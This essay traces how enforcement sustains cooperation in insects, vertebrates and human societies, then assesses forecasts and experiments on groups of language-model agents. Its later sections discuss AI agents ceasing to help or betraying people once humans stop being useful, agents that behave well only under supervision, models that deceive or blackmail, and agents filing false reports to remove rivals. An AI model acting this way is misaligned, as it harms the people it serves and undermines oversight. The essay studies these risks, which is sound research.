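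The thesis loses much more support among vertebrates. Vampire bats and starlings don't support it, since their cooperation seems to depend on exchange. Raihani and Bshary count only a handful of non-human species with documented punishment, mainly cleaner fish, their clients and vervet monkeys. When vervet groups meet, females punish males that do not join the fight, and males punish females that start a fight. Some cichlids may also punish, but meerkats and house mice showed no sign of punishing idle helpers. Ferrari and König refer to a growing list of species in which punishment seems to play no role.

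Enforcement is also more lenient among kin in some cases. García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024), in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, report that cichlid helpers must help breeders to stay in a territory, but that breeders accept less help from relatives. The Mentawai likewise demand compensation less often within a clan.

Under the narrow definition, enforcement is central to the largest insect colonies and widespread in human societies. Many vertebrate groups of a few dozen animals seem to manage with little of it. This suggests that bigger groups may need enforcement that smaller ones can do without.

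### How group size changes the mechanism

Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, examine how selection for helping changes as groups grow. Helping can spread if the helper gains directly, if others help in return, or if the recipients are relatives. All three advantages eventually shrink as groups get larger.

A helper's direct gain shrinks as the group grows because the helper has to share the benefit with more members. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit to produce 10 units that the whole group divides equally. It gets back 2 units in a group of five, which is a net gain, but only 0.1 in a group of 100, which is a net loss. Extra helpers also tend to add less, as when the second animal to watch for predators adds less safety than the first. In some cases, though, more helpers make each one more useful, at least up to a point. Bark beetles, for example, can overcome a conifer's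 defences only by attacking in large numbers.

Reciprocity has a different problem, which Sigmund raises in *Punish or perish?*. It is unclear whom to reciprocate with when a group contains both a cooperator and a cheat. In a pair, a player can stop helping a cheat without harming anyone else, but a member who stops contributing to a joint project also hurts those who did their part.

One solution is a rule such as "help if at least so many of the others helped last time". Powers and Lehmann report that in randomly formed groups, the only stable rule of this kind is the strictest, which is to help only if all the others did. If 90% of a population follow this rule and the rest never help, the chance that a follower's companions in a group of *n* are all followers is

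0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

That gives 0.9 for a pair, about 0.14 for a group of 20 and about 0.00003 for a group of 100. Nearly every group of 100 contains a cheat, and a single cheat makes everyone else stop cooperating.

More tolerant rules do somewhat better. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, modelled bands of people drawn at random from a larger population that shares a language. Some people contribute at first and continue only if enough of the band, about a quarter, also contribute. When these cooperators are rare, they can spread only if they sometimes end up in the same band. By the model's formula, if relatedness within the larger population is 0.05, a cooperator in a band of 10 has about a 10% chance of being one of at least three. In a band of 40, the chance of being one of at least ten is only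 about 2%.

Boyd and colleagues found that tolerant cooperators could spread if bands were small and relatedness was at the high end of the estimates for foragers. Even then, they remained a minority among non-cooperators. The researchers concluded that punishment explains high levels of cooperation better than conditional helping.

Memory also limits how many partners a person can keep track of. In an experiment that Powers and Lehmann describe, people had to remember whether each of 15 partners had cooperated the last time. They were wrong 24% of the time, about the error rate of someone who remembers half the partners and guesses the rest.

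### Knowing a stranger's reputation

Indirect reciprocity does not require the same partners to meet again, so it might seem well suited to large societies. Suppose that people help anyone whose record is good or unknown, and refuse anyone they know to have withheld help. Let *q* be the chance of knowing a partner's record. A steady helper pays *c* and receives *b* in each round. A cheat pays nothing and receives *b* only when its record is unknown, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better when *b* − *c* exceeds (1 − *q*)*b*, or

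*q* > *c*/*b*.

Reputation can sustain cooperation when *q*, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *q* in place of relatedness. If the helper loses 2 and the recipient gains 10, people need to know a partner's reputation more than 20% of the time. If the recipient gains only 3, they need to know it more than 67% of the time.

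Members of larger groups are usually less likely to know one another's reputations. Powers and Lehmann describe simulations in which ten randomly chosen members saw each act. Helping was stable in groups of 20, where the observers made up half the group, but very rare in groups of 100, where they made up a tenth. The 20% needed in the easier example lies between these two shares.

News can spread further through gossip than through direct observation, and several reports about a person are more reliable than one. But experiments have tested this mainly in groups of about ten. In larger groups the news passes through more people, any of whom may make a mistake or lie. Many models assume that people misjudge reputations equally often in groups of any size, which makes indirect reciprocity look more scalable than it probably is.

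Reputation can make punishment more efficient. In an experiment described by Sigmund, some players could both fine each other and refuse to help people with a bad record. They used fewer fines than players who could only fine, aimed them more at free riders, and raised their contributions more.

### Few breeders or strong institutions

Insect colonies avoid the limits on reciprocity because their cooperation does not depend on remembering individuals. Their relatedness does not fall as they add workers because it depends on the number of breeders. A honeybee colony with 65,000 workers has an average relatedness of 0.3 because one queen lays nearly all the eggs. If 100 unrelated queens shared the laying equally, the average would be close to zero.

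Powers and Lehmann conclude that helping in very large groups occurs only in societies with few breeders, like those of social insects, and in societies with institutions that promote cooperation, like those of people. Different evolutionary mechanisms sustain the two kinds of society, though they may look alike. The Argentine ant's supercolonies have many queens and no institutions, which is one reason to doubt that they will last.

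Punishment also weakens as cheats become more numerous, so it does not automatically solve the problem of scale. Suppose a village can impose penalties worth 100 in total, and each person loses 2 by helping. With five cheats, each is penalised 20 and would do better to help. With 100 cheats, each is penalised only 1 and has no reason to change. Powers and Lehmann criticise models and experiments in which every cheat suffers the full value of a common punishment fund, however many cheats there are. They also note that monitoring everyone is harder in a larger group. Courts and police can help with both problems, but people have to pay for them.

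### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Economists study the underlying problem with a game about a common fund. In Sigmund's version, six players each receive $10 and may put it in the fund. The experimenter triples the fund and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with $30. If one player keeps the $10 while the others contribute, that player finishes with $35 and the others with $25. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, but if nobody contributes, they all finish with only their original $10.

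Fines can make cheating unprofitable, but they create another free-rider problem. People who contribute but leave the punishing to others enjoy the same cooperation without the expense of punishing. As these second-order free riders become more common, fewer people punish, and eventually cheating becomes profitable again. Henrich and Boyd (2001) add that even if punishers benefit personally, punishment may spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common.

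Sigmund also points out that punishers can keep cheats out of a population when punishers are common, but a few punishers cannot take over a population of cheats. A lone punisher among many cheats has to punish nearly everyone, which harms the punisher a great deal and each cheat very little.

One remedy is to punish people who fail to punish, but this requires third-order punishers for those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Sigmund wrote in 2007 that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment, and Mathew heard of no direct case among the Turkana.

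Several models offer ways out:

- People may copy whatever most others do. This can keep punishment common, but it also makes it harder for punishment to spread when it is rare.
- People may be free to stay out of the joint project. When cheats take over, others leave, and cooperation can begin again among the few who remain.
- Punishers may act together. Boyd (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, takes this approach, and the Turkana practice of agreeing on a beating beforehand resembles it.
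- Punishment may benefit the punisher under more realistic assumptions. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, ran simulations of this kind, in which punishment evolved through advantages to individuals.

The problem of individuals leaving punishment to others is also less severe once cooperation is common. If almost nobody cheats, punishers rarely have to act, so those who shirk avoid very little effort. Insects probably escape the problem because policing is easy for them too. A worker bee can eat another worker's egg quickly and without a fight, and she benefits from the brothers raised in its place.

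### Punishment can preserve any rule

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour if people interact repeatedly. Boyd and colleagues describe the range of these behaviours as "prosocial helping, ruthless spite, and everything in between".

In a hypothetical village, everyone must stand in a cold river at dawn, which leaves each villager 2 points worse off and benefits nobody. The others impose a penalty of 10 points on anyone who stays away or refuses to help impose the penalty, so each villager is better off obeying. Punishment can sustain such a rule whether or not it helps the village, as long as the penalty exceeds the loss from obeying.

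Once established, a harmful rule can therefore be as stable as a useful one. Why a particular rule arose is a separate question, and competition between groups and unequal power may both be part of the answer.

Punishment can also do harm when it enforces a good rule. Raihani and Bshary report that people frequently punish cooperators or people who have done nothing wrong. In the best-known experiments with fines, contributions rose to nearly 100%. But Sigmund notes that average earnings were usually lower in the rounds with fines, because players lost money both to the fines and to the fees for imposing them.

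For these reasons, the recurrence of enforcement is weak evidence that large societies will be good. Large-scale cooperation may often require enforcement, but the same methods can support fair shares for everyone, a queen's monopoly on reproduction or a cattle raid.

### Ancestry, kinship and selective reporting

The table's six rows share too much ancestry to count as six independent cases. Four consist mostly or entirely of mammals, and since people are apes, the last row is a branch of the fourth, the primates. Within the primate row, the generosity of marmosets and tamarins counts as a single case. Ants, bees and wasps also share a way of determining sex that lets unmated workers produce sons, which gives other workers a reason to police reproduction. The broadest comparison is therefore between two distant lineages, insects and vertebrates, which have less in common than the number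 of positive marks suggests.

Scale is also hard to separate from kinship. The animal societies with the most members are mostly families, and the vertebrates that cooperate with non-relatives mostly live in small groups. If policing is common in insects and reciprocity in vertebrates, the cause could be group size, relatedness or the ability to recognise individuals. Comparisons within a species are more informative. The best evidence that scale itself matters comes from the Florida carpenter ant, whose workers police each other only in large colonies, and from the 15 human populations that played economic games. But the ant result comes from one species, and the human results are correlations.

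Every row of the table covers animals that cooperate, so the table cannot show that uncooperative species lack these traits. Some uncooperative species have something similar to punishment. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and destroy the whole nest if the owner throws the egg out. This may teach the host to accept the next egg, but it protects a parasite, not a cooperative group. Retaliation can therefore evolve without large-scale cooperation, so finding it in a cooperative species does not show that cooperation produced it.

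Finally, researchers tend to look for traits where they expect to find them, and surprising results attract the most attention. The capuchin that threw its cucumber became famous, but the much larger analysis by Ritov and colleagues found no significant effect. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only cases where somebody looked for enforcement.

Errors in the other direction, where a trait is present but missed, are just as likely for traits that are hard to detect. Researchers found reciprocity in superb starlings, for example, only after collecting many years of records. According to Carter, some theorists are trying to explain why reciprocity is so rare in animals, while others think that researchers have underestimated it. The "untested" marks for dolphins and whales are a more extreme example. Because their societies evolved separately from those of primates, testing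 these animals for fairness and punishment would add more to the comparison than another study of chimpanzees.

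## The argument from evolved societies to AI collectives

Developers now often run AI agents in groups. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. An AI collective is a group of agents that interact repeatedly on shared or competing tasks. Like people in a village, these agents can help, deceive or free-ride on each other, so several writers have used the evolution of cooperation to predict how AI systems will behave.

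### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Large-scale cooperation favours certain moral-seeming traits.
2. It favours them because of the structure of the problem, such as the temptation to free-ride, and not because of anything peculiar to living things.
3. AI collectives face a problem with the same structure.
4. Training or deployment selects the collectives that succeed at it.

If all four are true, AI collectives will tend to acquire the traits. This is reassuring only if the traits will also benefit people, who may not belong to the collective.

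The evidence from animals and human societies supports the first premise mainly for enforcement. It therefore gives some reason to expect large AI collectives to have some way of suppressing free-riding, but much less reason to expect them to be kind.

### One problem, several solutions

The second premise is partly right. Direct reciprocity benefits an agent when *wb* > *c*, and reputation sustains helping when *q* > *c*/*b*. Neither formula has a term for genes, so both should apply to any agents that adjust their behaviour to what they gain and lose, including programs. But a marmoset's readiness to feed others probably evolved from caring for young, which software does not do. So unrequested helping, perhaps the most attractive of the five traits, may also depend the most on biology.

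The same problem can also have different solutions. A hive and a city both limit free riding, but policing in a hive favours its queen, while a city may protect equal rights. Even if an AI collective faced the same problem, we could not infer which solution it would reach.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers a similar question about intelligent life on other planets. The paper suggests starting with human values and checking whether biological and cultural evolution systematically favour each one. A value they favour is probably common among evolved species, while one they don't may be an accident of our history. Oesterheld warns that it is easy to invent a story that makes any human value look inevitable.

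Convergent evolution gives some reason to doubt such stories. Dolphins also form alliances, for example, which suggests that human alliances are not an accident, but fairness has no equally clear parallel in other species. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, go further and argue that human morality is so varied and so dependent on history that a "universally moral" AI is an ill-defined idea. Curry and colleagues found near-universal approval of seven cooperative acts, which counts against the most extreme version of this view, though that agreement could itself be an inherited accident.

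### Moral codes as agreements

*Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024) gives an optimistic version of the argument that does not require the agents to start out kind. It describes a hypothetical group of intelligent agents that can negotiate but have different, selfish goals. One wants to make paperclips by any means available, another wants to profit from voluntary trade, and a third wants to preserve biodiversity without violence. All three can gain by cooperating, because protection from attack and access to computing power are useful for almost any goal.

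Hutchins uses "moral code" to mean the limits an agent accepts on its own actions. To judge a rule, an agent works out what would happen if everybody followed it. The paperclip maker might benefit from being allowed to kill its rivals, but if every agent were allowed to, this would get in the way of all their goals. The agents therefore bargain over a common code, then punish or exclude those that break it. If the paperclip maker rejected the code, the other agents would join forces to eliminate it, so it has a selfish reason to accept.

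Hutchins expects the agents to arrive at many familiar human rules, including honesty, respect for property and a ban on harming others, and hopes that such a code will be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Researchers could run groups of simple AI agents under different codes and keep the codes that work best, which would be more reliable than thought experiments.

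This resembles Boehm's account of foragers who restrain a would-be ruler, and it depends on the same condition, that the others are together strong enough to stop the strongest. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* explains why this condition may not hold for AI. A person who kills a rival does not gain the rival's abilities, but a country that conquers another gains its land and industry. An AI system might similarly take over a rival's computing power, and so gain more from attack than from trade.

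Punishment can also stabilise almost any norm, so a stable code is not necessarily good. Hutchins partly avoids this problem by defining the best codes as those that most benefit the individual agents in the group. But that standard excludes anyone outside the group.

### Does wealth make helping cheaper?

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives a different reason for optimism. The Fermi paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to be common in the universe, yet we see no sign of it. Vallstrom suggests that old civilisations and advanced AIs come under pressure to cooperate, and that they gain too little from extra resources to have reason to fill whole galaxies.

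When food has diminishing returns, a forager with more of it loses less by giving some away. Suppose that two foragers search separately, and that each doubling of a forager's food adds 1 to its benefit (the benefit is the base-2 logarithm of the amount). One brings home 16 units and the other only 1. If the lucky forager gives away 7 units, its benefit falls from 4 to about 3.2, while the other's rises from 0 to 3. The giver gains on average if the chance that the other will return an equally valuable favour is above about 28%. A forager with 160 units would lose only 0.06 by giving away 7, so a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

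Vallstrom also simulated how offers evolve when players divide a sum and the more generous ones get better partners. Offers settled at around half the sum, or rose above half when good partners added to the proposer's gains. The pairing rule probably explains much of this result, because it guarantees better partners to more generous players.

The human evidence is mixed. Vallstrom cites experiments in which people reject unfair offers less often as the sum grows, and counts this as a sign of cooperation. But Vallstrom also cites experiments in which people give away a smaller share of larger sums, and others in which they lie more readily when more money is at stake.

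According to Vallstrom, the same pressure applies to AIs that meet the conditions for evolution. The pressure also requires diminishing returns, which an AI system may not have. A forager with a full stomach gains little from more food, but a system that earns the same reward for every sale gains as much from the last sale as from the first. Extra resources may still bring such a system less and less, as Vallstrom notes they do in research. The absence of visible aliens adds little support to the argument, since the sky would look the same if there were no advanced civilisations.

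### Recognising a norm and following it

A 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, examines which norms intelligent beings could identify even if they shared no history. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who must meet in Paris tomorrow but cannot contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious place and time.

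The essay applies this reasoning to moral questions. Suppose beings from all kinds of successful civilisations had to answer "Is stealing good or bad?", and each tried to give the most common answer. The argument for "bad" is short, since any group that makes plans needs to know what resources it will have, and theft upsets those plans. The argument for "good" needs special assumptions. Every being can notice this difference and expect the others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious choice.

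The norm is also useful at every scale, from people in a town to countries and civilisations. The essay argues that such norms become more common because they help civilisations grow.

However, a being can recognise a norm without endorsing or following it. The essay cites its author's memory of communities where everyone knew that the expected answer about sex before marriage was "bad", although most people were having it. The essay accepts that AIs might likewise recognise a norm and break it. It argues that they would often benefit from following such norms because others would trust them more, but this is a good reason only for an AI that needs others' trust.

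In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that a civilisation of raiders would consider stealing from its own members bad but stealing from outsiders good. The author replied that groups also belong to a larger system, which theft between them harms. This explains why a norm against theft between groups would be useful, but not who would enforce it, and the reader pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales. Ant supercolonies are peaceful internally along thousands of kilometres of coast but still fight at their borders.

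Another reader described shutting down AI coding agents that had gone wrong and taking back their computing resources, as the agents do with their own sub-agents. The reader suggested that theft might never become a moral issue in a civilisation organised like this. The author questioned whether an agent whose work others constantly take over is a separate agent. If it is only part of a larger system, taking its resources is not theft. This raises a difficulty for the third premise, because a collective faces a problem of cooperation only if its members have interests that can conflict.

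### What selection would reward

Developers keep some AI systems and discard others, so some selection occurs, but it may not reward cooperation. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay about civilisations that spread through space, argues that competition favours whatever values lead to expansion. If some colonists want to expand as fast as possible and others only when it is safe, the fast group will, all else being equal, end up with more territory. Cautious colonists who join the fast group to make it safer will slow it down, so they will tend to lose influence or change their minds.

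The main counter-argument is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to expand. A civilisation that cares about welfare could settle space first and pursue welfare later. Kind and unkind values would then do about equally well in competition. The essay treats this as a serious objection and leaves open how strong the selection would be. One commenter adds that selection would need many different competitors, a long time and some way for the successful ones to multiply or gain influence. If developers fix an AI system's values early and permanently, later competition cannot change them.

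Kindness and expansion can also go together, since a collective that cooperates well may grow faster. Much depends on how developers select agents. Comparing whole teams and copying the best favours agents that help their team, whereas scoring each agent separately may favour agents that take credit for others' work.

Selecting AIs as teams has its own danger, because a team that developers train to beat other teams may learn to treat outsiders as rivals. Caleiro (2021) notes in *Altruism* that many theories trace cooperation within groups to conflict between groups, but considers altruism a workable strategy on a large scale.

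### People as outsiders

Humans could be among those outsiders. Hutchins sees a serious and likely danger that AI agents will deal mainly with each other and come to treat humans as irrelevant or as competitors.

Reciprocity gives people little protection if they have little to offer. Suppose an AI system loses *c* each time it helps people and gains *b* each time they help it. It does better to keep helping as long as *wb* > *c*, where *w* is again the chance of another exchange. If *w* is 0.9, *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, then *wb* is 9 and helping is worthwhile. If people's help becomes worth only 2, *wb* falls to 1.8 and a purely selfish system does better to stop. Hutchins similarly argues that AI systems will probably keep cooperating while people do something useful for them, such as maintaining data centres. The danger rises sharply if AI outcompetes people at most work.

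Hutchins compares an agent that cooperates only for its own benefit to a psychopath, who may treat people well for years and then betray them as soon as doing so is advantageous. This is a serious weakness in any plan to make AI safe through self-interest alone. The agents would have to care about people for some other reason, or people would have to keep enough power to ensure that betrayal would leave the agents worse off.

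Neighbouring groups of bonobos can live peacefully, which shows that hostility to outsiders is not inevitable. But their peace may depend on personal bonds, so it is a poor guide to how a powerful AI collective would treat people.

### Copies, rewards and operators

AI agents differ from animals in several ways that affect the third and fourth premises. Copies of one model resemble clones because they have the same trained weights. Animal clones have good reason to cooperate because they carry the same genes. Copies of a model have no genes to pass on, but they may have another reason to cooperate.

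Oesterheld describes a game in which 20 players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, while one who defects receives $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. Exact copies in the same situation will all make the same choice, so some decision theorists argue that each of them should cooperate. This argument does not depend on reputation, punishment or repeated interaction.

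Real AI agents might not reason this way. Copies of a model usually have different instructions and information, so they may not make the same choices. Hutchins expects they would still have to solve a difficult coordination problem.

Developers also design the rewards that agents receive in training. Suppose that an agent's reward is its own score plus a fraction *s* of each other agent's score. Helping another agent then raises the helper's reward when

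*sb* > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule with *s* in place of relatedness, except that a developer chooses *s*. When *s* is 0, each agent works only for itself, and when *s* is 1, it values every teammate's score as much as its own. The formula includes benefits to people only if the developer adds them. An AI collective could therefore be far more cooperative than any group of unrelated animals even if its rewards gave it no reason to help people.

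Operators can also enforce rules from outside, for example by monitoring agents, undoing their actions and shutting them down. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) recommends creating conditions in which cooperative traits can compete, so that they do not lose out in an unregulated environment. If operators enforce rules well, the agents may not need to police each other. But agents that behave well only under supervision may stop when it ends, as many honeybee workers do when their colony loses its queen.

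Most of today's AI agents use language models, which learn from human writing before developers train them further with rewards. They can therefore pick up human norms without any selection for group success. Sornette and colleagues argue that language models absorb the whole record of human dealings, including coercion as well as laws and contracts. They suggest that models that deceive or blackmail are reproducing what people do when power or information is very unequal. If so, both good and bad conduct in an AI collective may come from the models' training text, not from the demands of cooperation.

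Finally, AI agents need not reproduce. Much of the conflict in animal groups is over who breeds, and agents without offspring don't have this conflict, although they may compete for reward or computing time. Developers do most of the selection among agents by deciding which models to copy and what to train them on. The fourth premise is therefore hard to apply in general, because one company may select for teamwork and another for speed.

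### Three forecasts

Taken together, the premises and the differences lead to three rival forecasts, each of which suits a different kind of collective.

| Forecast | Where it is most likely | What the agents would do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-like | Copies of one model that share a reward | Help members freely, remove failing ones and ignore fair shares | They favour copies of themselves over other agents with equally good records |
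| Market-like | Agents that work for different owners | Return favours, check reputations and leave poor partners | Cooperation rises and falls with the chance of meeting again and the visibility of records |
| Imitation of human norms | Language models with little training in groups | Follow human customs, including unfair or coercive ones | The traits appear before any group training and change with the wording of a task, even when the rewards stay the same |

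If the members of an AI collective share rewards and are nearly identical, the insect-like forecast is that they would favour each other based more on membership than on conduct, as ants in a colony do. Researchers could test this by hiding which agents are copies and seeing whether the favouritism disappears. A model could also have learned to favour its own group from human writing, so researchers would have to check whether the favouritism increases as agents train on a shared reward.

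The formulas for reciprocity and reputation lead to the market-like forecast that agents will deal fairly with useful partners and show little generosity to anyone else. However, a language model might cooperate more in a repeated game only because people in its training text do so. A better test would be an unfamiliar task in which human customs are a poor guide. If agents learn to cooperate there only when it benefits them, that would support the forecast.

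Imitation is the most likely starting point for agents based on language models, since they learn from human writing before they work in groups. The other two forecasts describe how later training could change these agents. Researchers therefore need to compare the same agents before and after they train together, because observing a collective once cannot show which forecast is right.

The forecasts differ most usefully on how agents will treat people who can no longer contribute to a task. Agents that imitate human norms may keep helping them, as many people would. Market-like agents should help less as people become less useful. Insect-like agents should help only if their rewards include people's interests or they treat people as members of the group. Researchers can test this now by gradually reducing what a human partner contributes and recording whether the agents' help declines.

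## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have tested groups of language-model agents in many of the games that economists use in experiments with people. If the agents share, return favours or punish cheats, there are at least three possible explanations. Selection within the experiment may have favoured the behaviour, because successful agents survived or others copied them. The model may be imitating human text, which contains plenty of advice about fair play. Or the researchers may have asked for the behaviour in the prompt, the agent's written instructions. Only in the first case would the experiment show that cooperation itself produces the trait.

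### Generosity over ten generations

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource and paired them for 12 rounds. In each pair, a donor chose how much to give up, and the other agent received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never return the gift to its donor. But a donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, and how that partner's recipient had behaved before that. If every donor always gave all it had, the agents would finish with 30,720 units on average, but in any single round a donor keeps more by giving nothing.

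After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, was the only model whose agents became clearly richer over the generations. In its best run, donations rose by an average of 4.35% per generation, while in the best run of OpenAI's GPT-4o they fell by 1.65%. Results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall. One tenth-generation Claude strategy began by donating 62% of its resources, while a GPT-4o strategy from the same generation began with 6%.

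Cooperation failed in two of the five Claude runs, where first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity, but five runs are too few to establish that.

In a second version, donors could also give up some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect. Claude agents punished in 0.06% and ended up richer than they did without the option to punish. Perhaps the threat alone kept them generous, as the threat of eviction keeps gobies small. But Claude's results varied widely between runs, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the threat.

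Selection may not explain the rise in Claude's generosity either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may tend to revise advice in one direction, which would change the population's generosity even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, which their experiment cannot rule out.

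### Newer models and larger groups

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models from the same three companies, but in a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, which gave the players ample opportunity for direct reciprocity.

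The models wrote strategies under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, then turned them into computer code. In simulated populations of 12, the higher-scoring attitudes spread until one took over. Each attitude started with four agents, so by chance it would win a third of the runs. The cooperative attitude won 39% to 70% of the runs, depending on the model and the prompt.

This advantage was no longer clear when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggression then won 52% to 77% of the runs, around the 67% expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the newer models, although OpenAI's GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game. Because the games differ, we can't tell whether OpenAI's models have become more cooperative.

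The best evidence on scale comes from Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy written by one of three models. The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users then tended to copy the model and strategy type of those who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

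| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated the large groups in all three games, partly because a contributor's own return shrinks as the group grows. In the common-fund game, it falls from half of the contribution to about 3%. Small groups also vary more in composition, so some consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users copy their successful strategies.

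The assistants were anonymous and could not communicate, build reputations or punish anyone. The result therefore fits the idea that large groups need enforcement, but the assistants had no way to develop it.

### Gossip among strangers

Reputation might solve this problem if news about each agent spreads. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) with eight language models in several games. In the main game, a donor could help a recipient it would never meet again. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones of varying severity.

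Agents alternate between giving and receiving. A donor pays *c* now, and if its good name brings it help worth *b* in the next round, that help is worth *γb* today, where *γ* measures how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. Helping therefore pays when

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*,

provided that the game has no known end, the gossip is honest and agents refuse to help those who have refused others. This resembles the condition for reputation in large groups, with patience in place of the chance of knowing a partner's record. Universal refusal is stable too, so the mathematics alone cannot predict whether agents will cooperate.

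In the experiments, gossip consistently increased helping. Agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. They could also check gossip against their own experience, which made false messages less damaging.

Without gossip, a selfish agent has no reason to donate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated in that condition, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. Zhu and colleagues found that chat models often helped when it did not benefit them, while models built for step-by-step reasoning responded more to incentives. The chat models' unrewarded help looks like imitation of human text, and the reasoning models fit the market-like forecast better.

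This is the best evidence of reciprocity among AI agents, but the researchers told the agents to pursue their own interests and supplied the gossip system. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use reputation, but it did not test whether a group of them would invent it.

### Equal shares at any risk

The most relevant evidence on fairness suggests that some agents share evenly whether or not it makes sense. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

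If all six pay an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. Paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

The study tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When all six players used the same model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

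Huynh and colleagues then changed the prompt. Replacing phrases such as "climate account" with neutral wording made little difference. When told that only their own cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Instructions can therefore weaken agents' habit of contributing without making them respond sensibly to the risk.

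The even split may reflect human ideas of fairness, but it is also the most obvious answer. Dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds gives exactly 2, one of the three permitted contributions, and the original prompt contained two hints at an equal split.

The team also calculated which models would spread if users copied higher earners. In a population of six, the model that contributed least won, because the smallest contributor in a group always earns the most. In a population of 30, with random groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its share won at moderate and high risk. Groups with small contributors failed more often, which now lowered those contributors' earnings relative to models in other groups. A larger population can therefore favour cooperation, even though larger groups harm it.

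### Votes, penalties and false reports

Some experiments let agents make and enforce rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvested a shared resource without being told how their actions would affect their payoffs. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and they saw how well some of their peers were doing. Each round, they proposed and voted on a norm.

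Gupta and colleagues first ran the system with ten simple programs that followed fixed rules. When they switched off punishment in round 15, cooperation declined, much as honeybee workers start laying eggs when policing stops. The researchers report that punishment and learning from peers can also produce cooperation among language models, though some models sustain it much better than others. They, rather than the agents, provided the voting system.

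Agents can also turn enforcement against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of 4 to 64 agents marketing for companies on social media, competing as chatbots or sharing a fishery. Every agent had a set of norms and could report others that broke them. Half the agents were bad actors. The researchers had trained some of these on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations, and had told others to win at all costs.

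At first, any report removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the specially trained bad actors filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery simulation, the bad actors mostly reported real offenders, probably because removing an overfisher leaves more fish for everyone else, whereas removing any competitor helps in a contest for customers. The bad actors in the fishery enforced a rule they were prepared to break themselves, like worker bees that eat others' eggs and lay their own.

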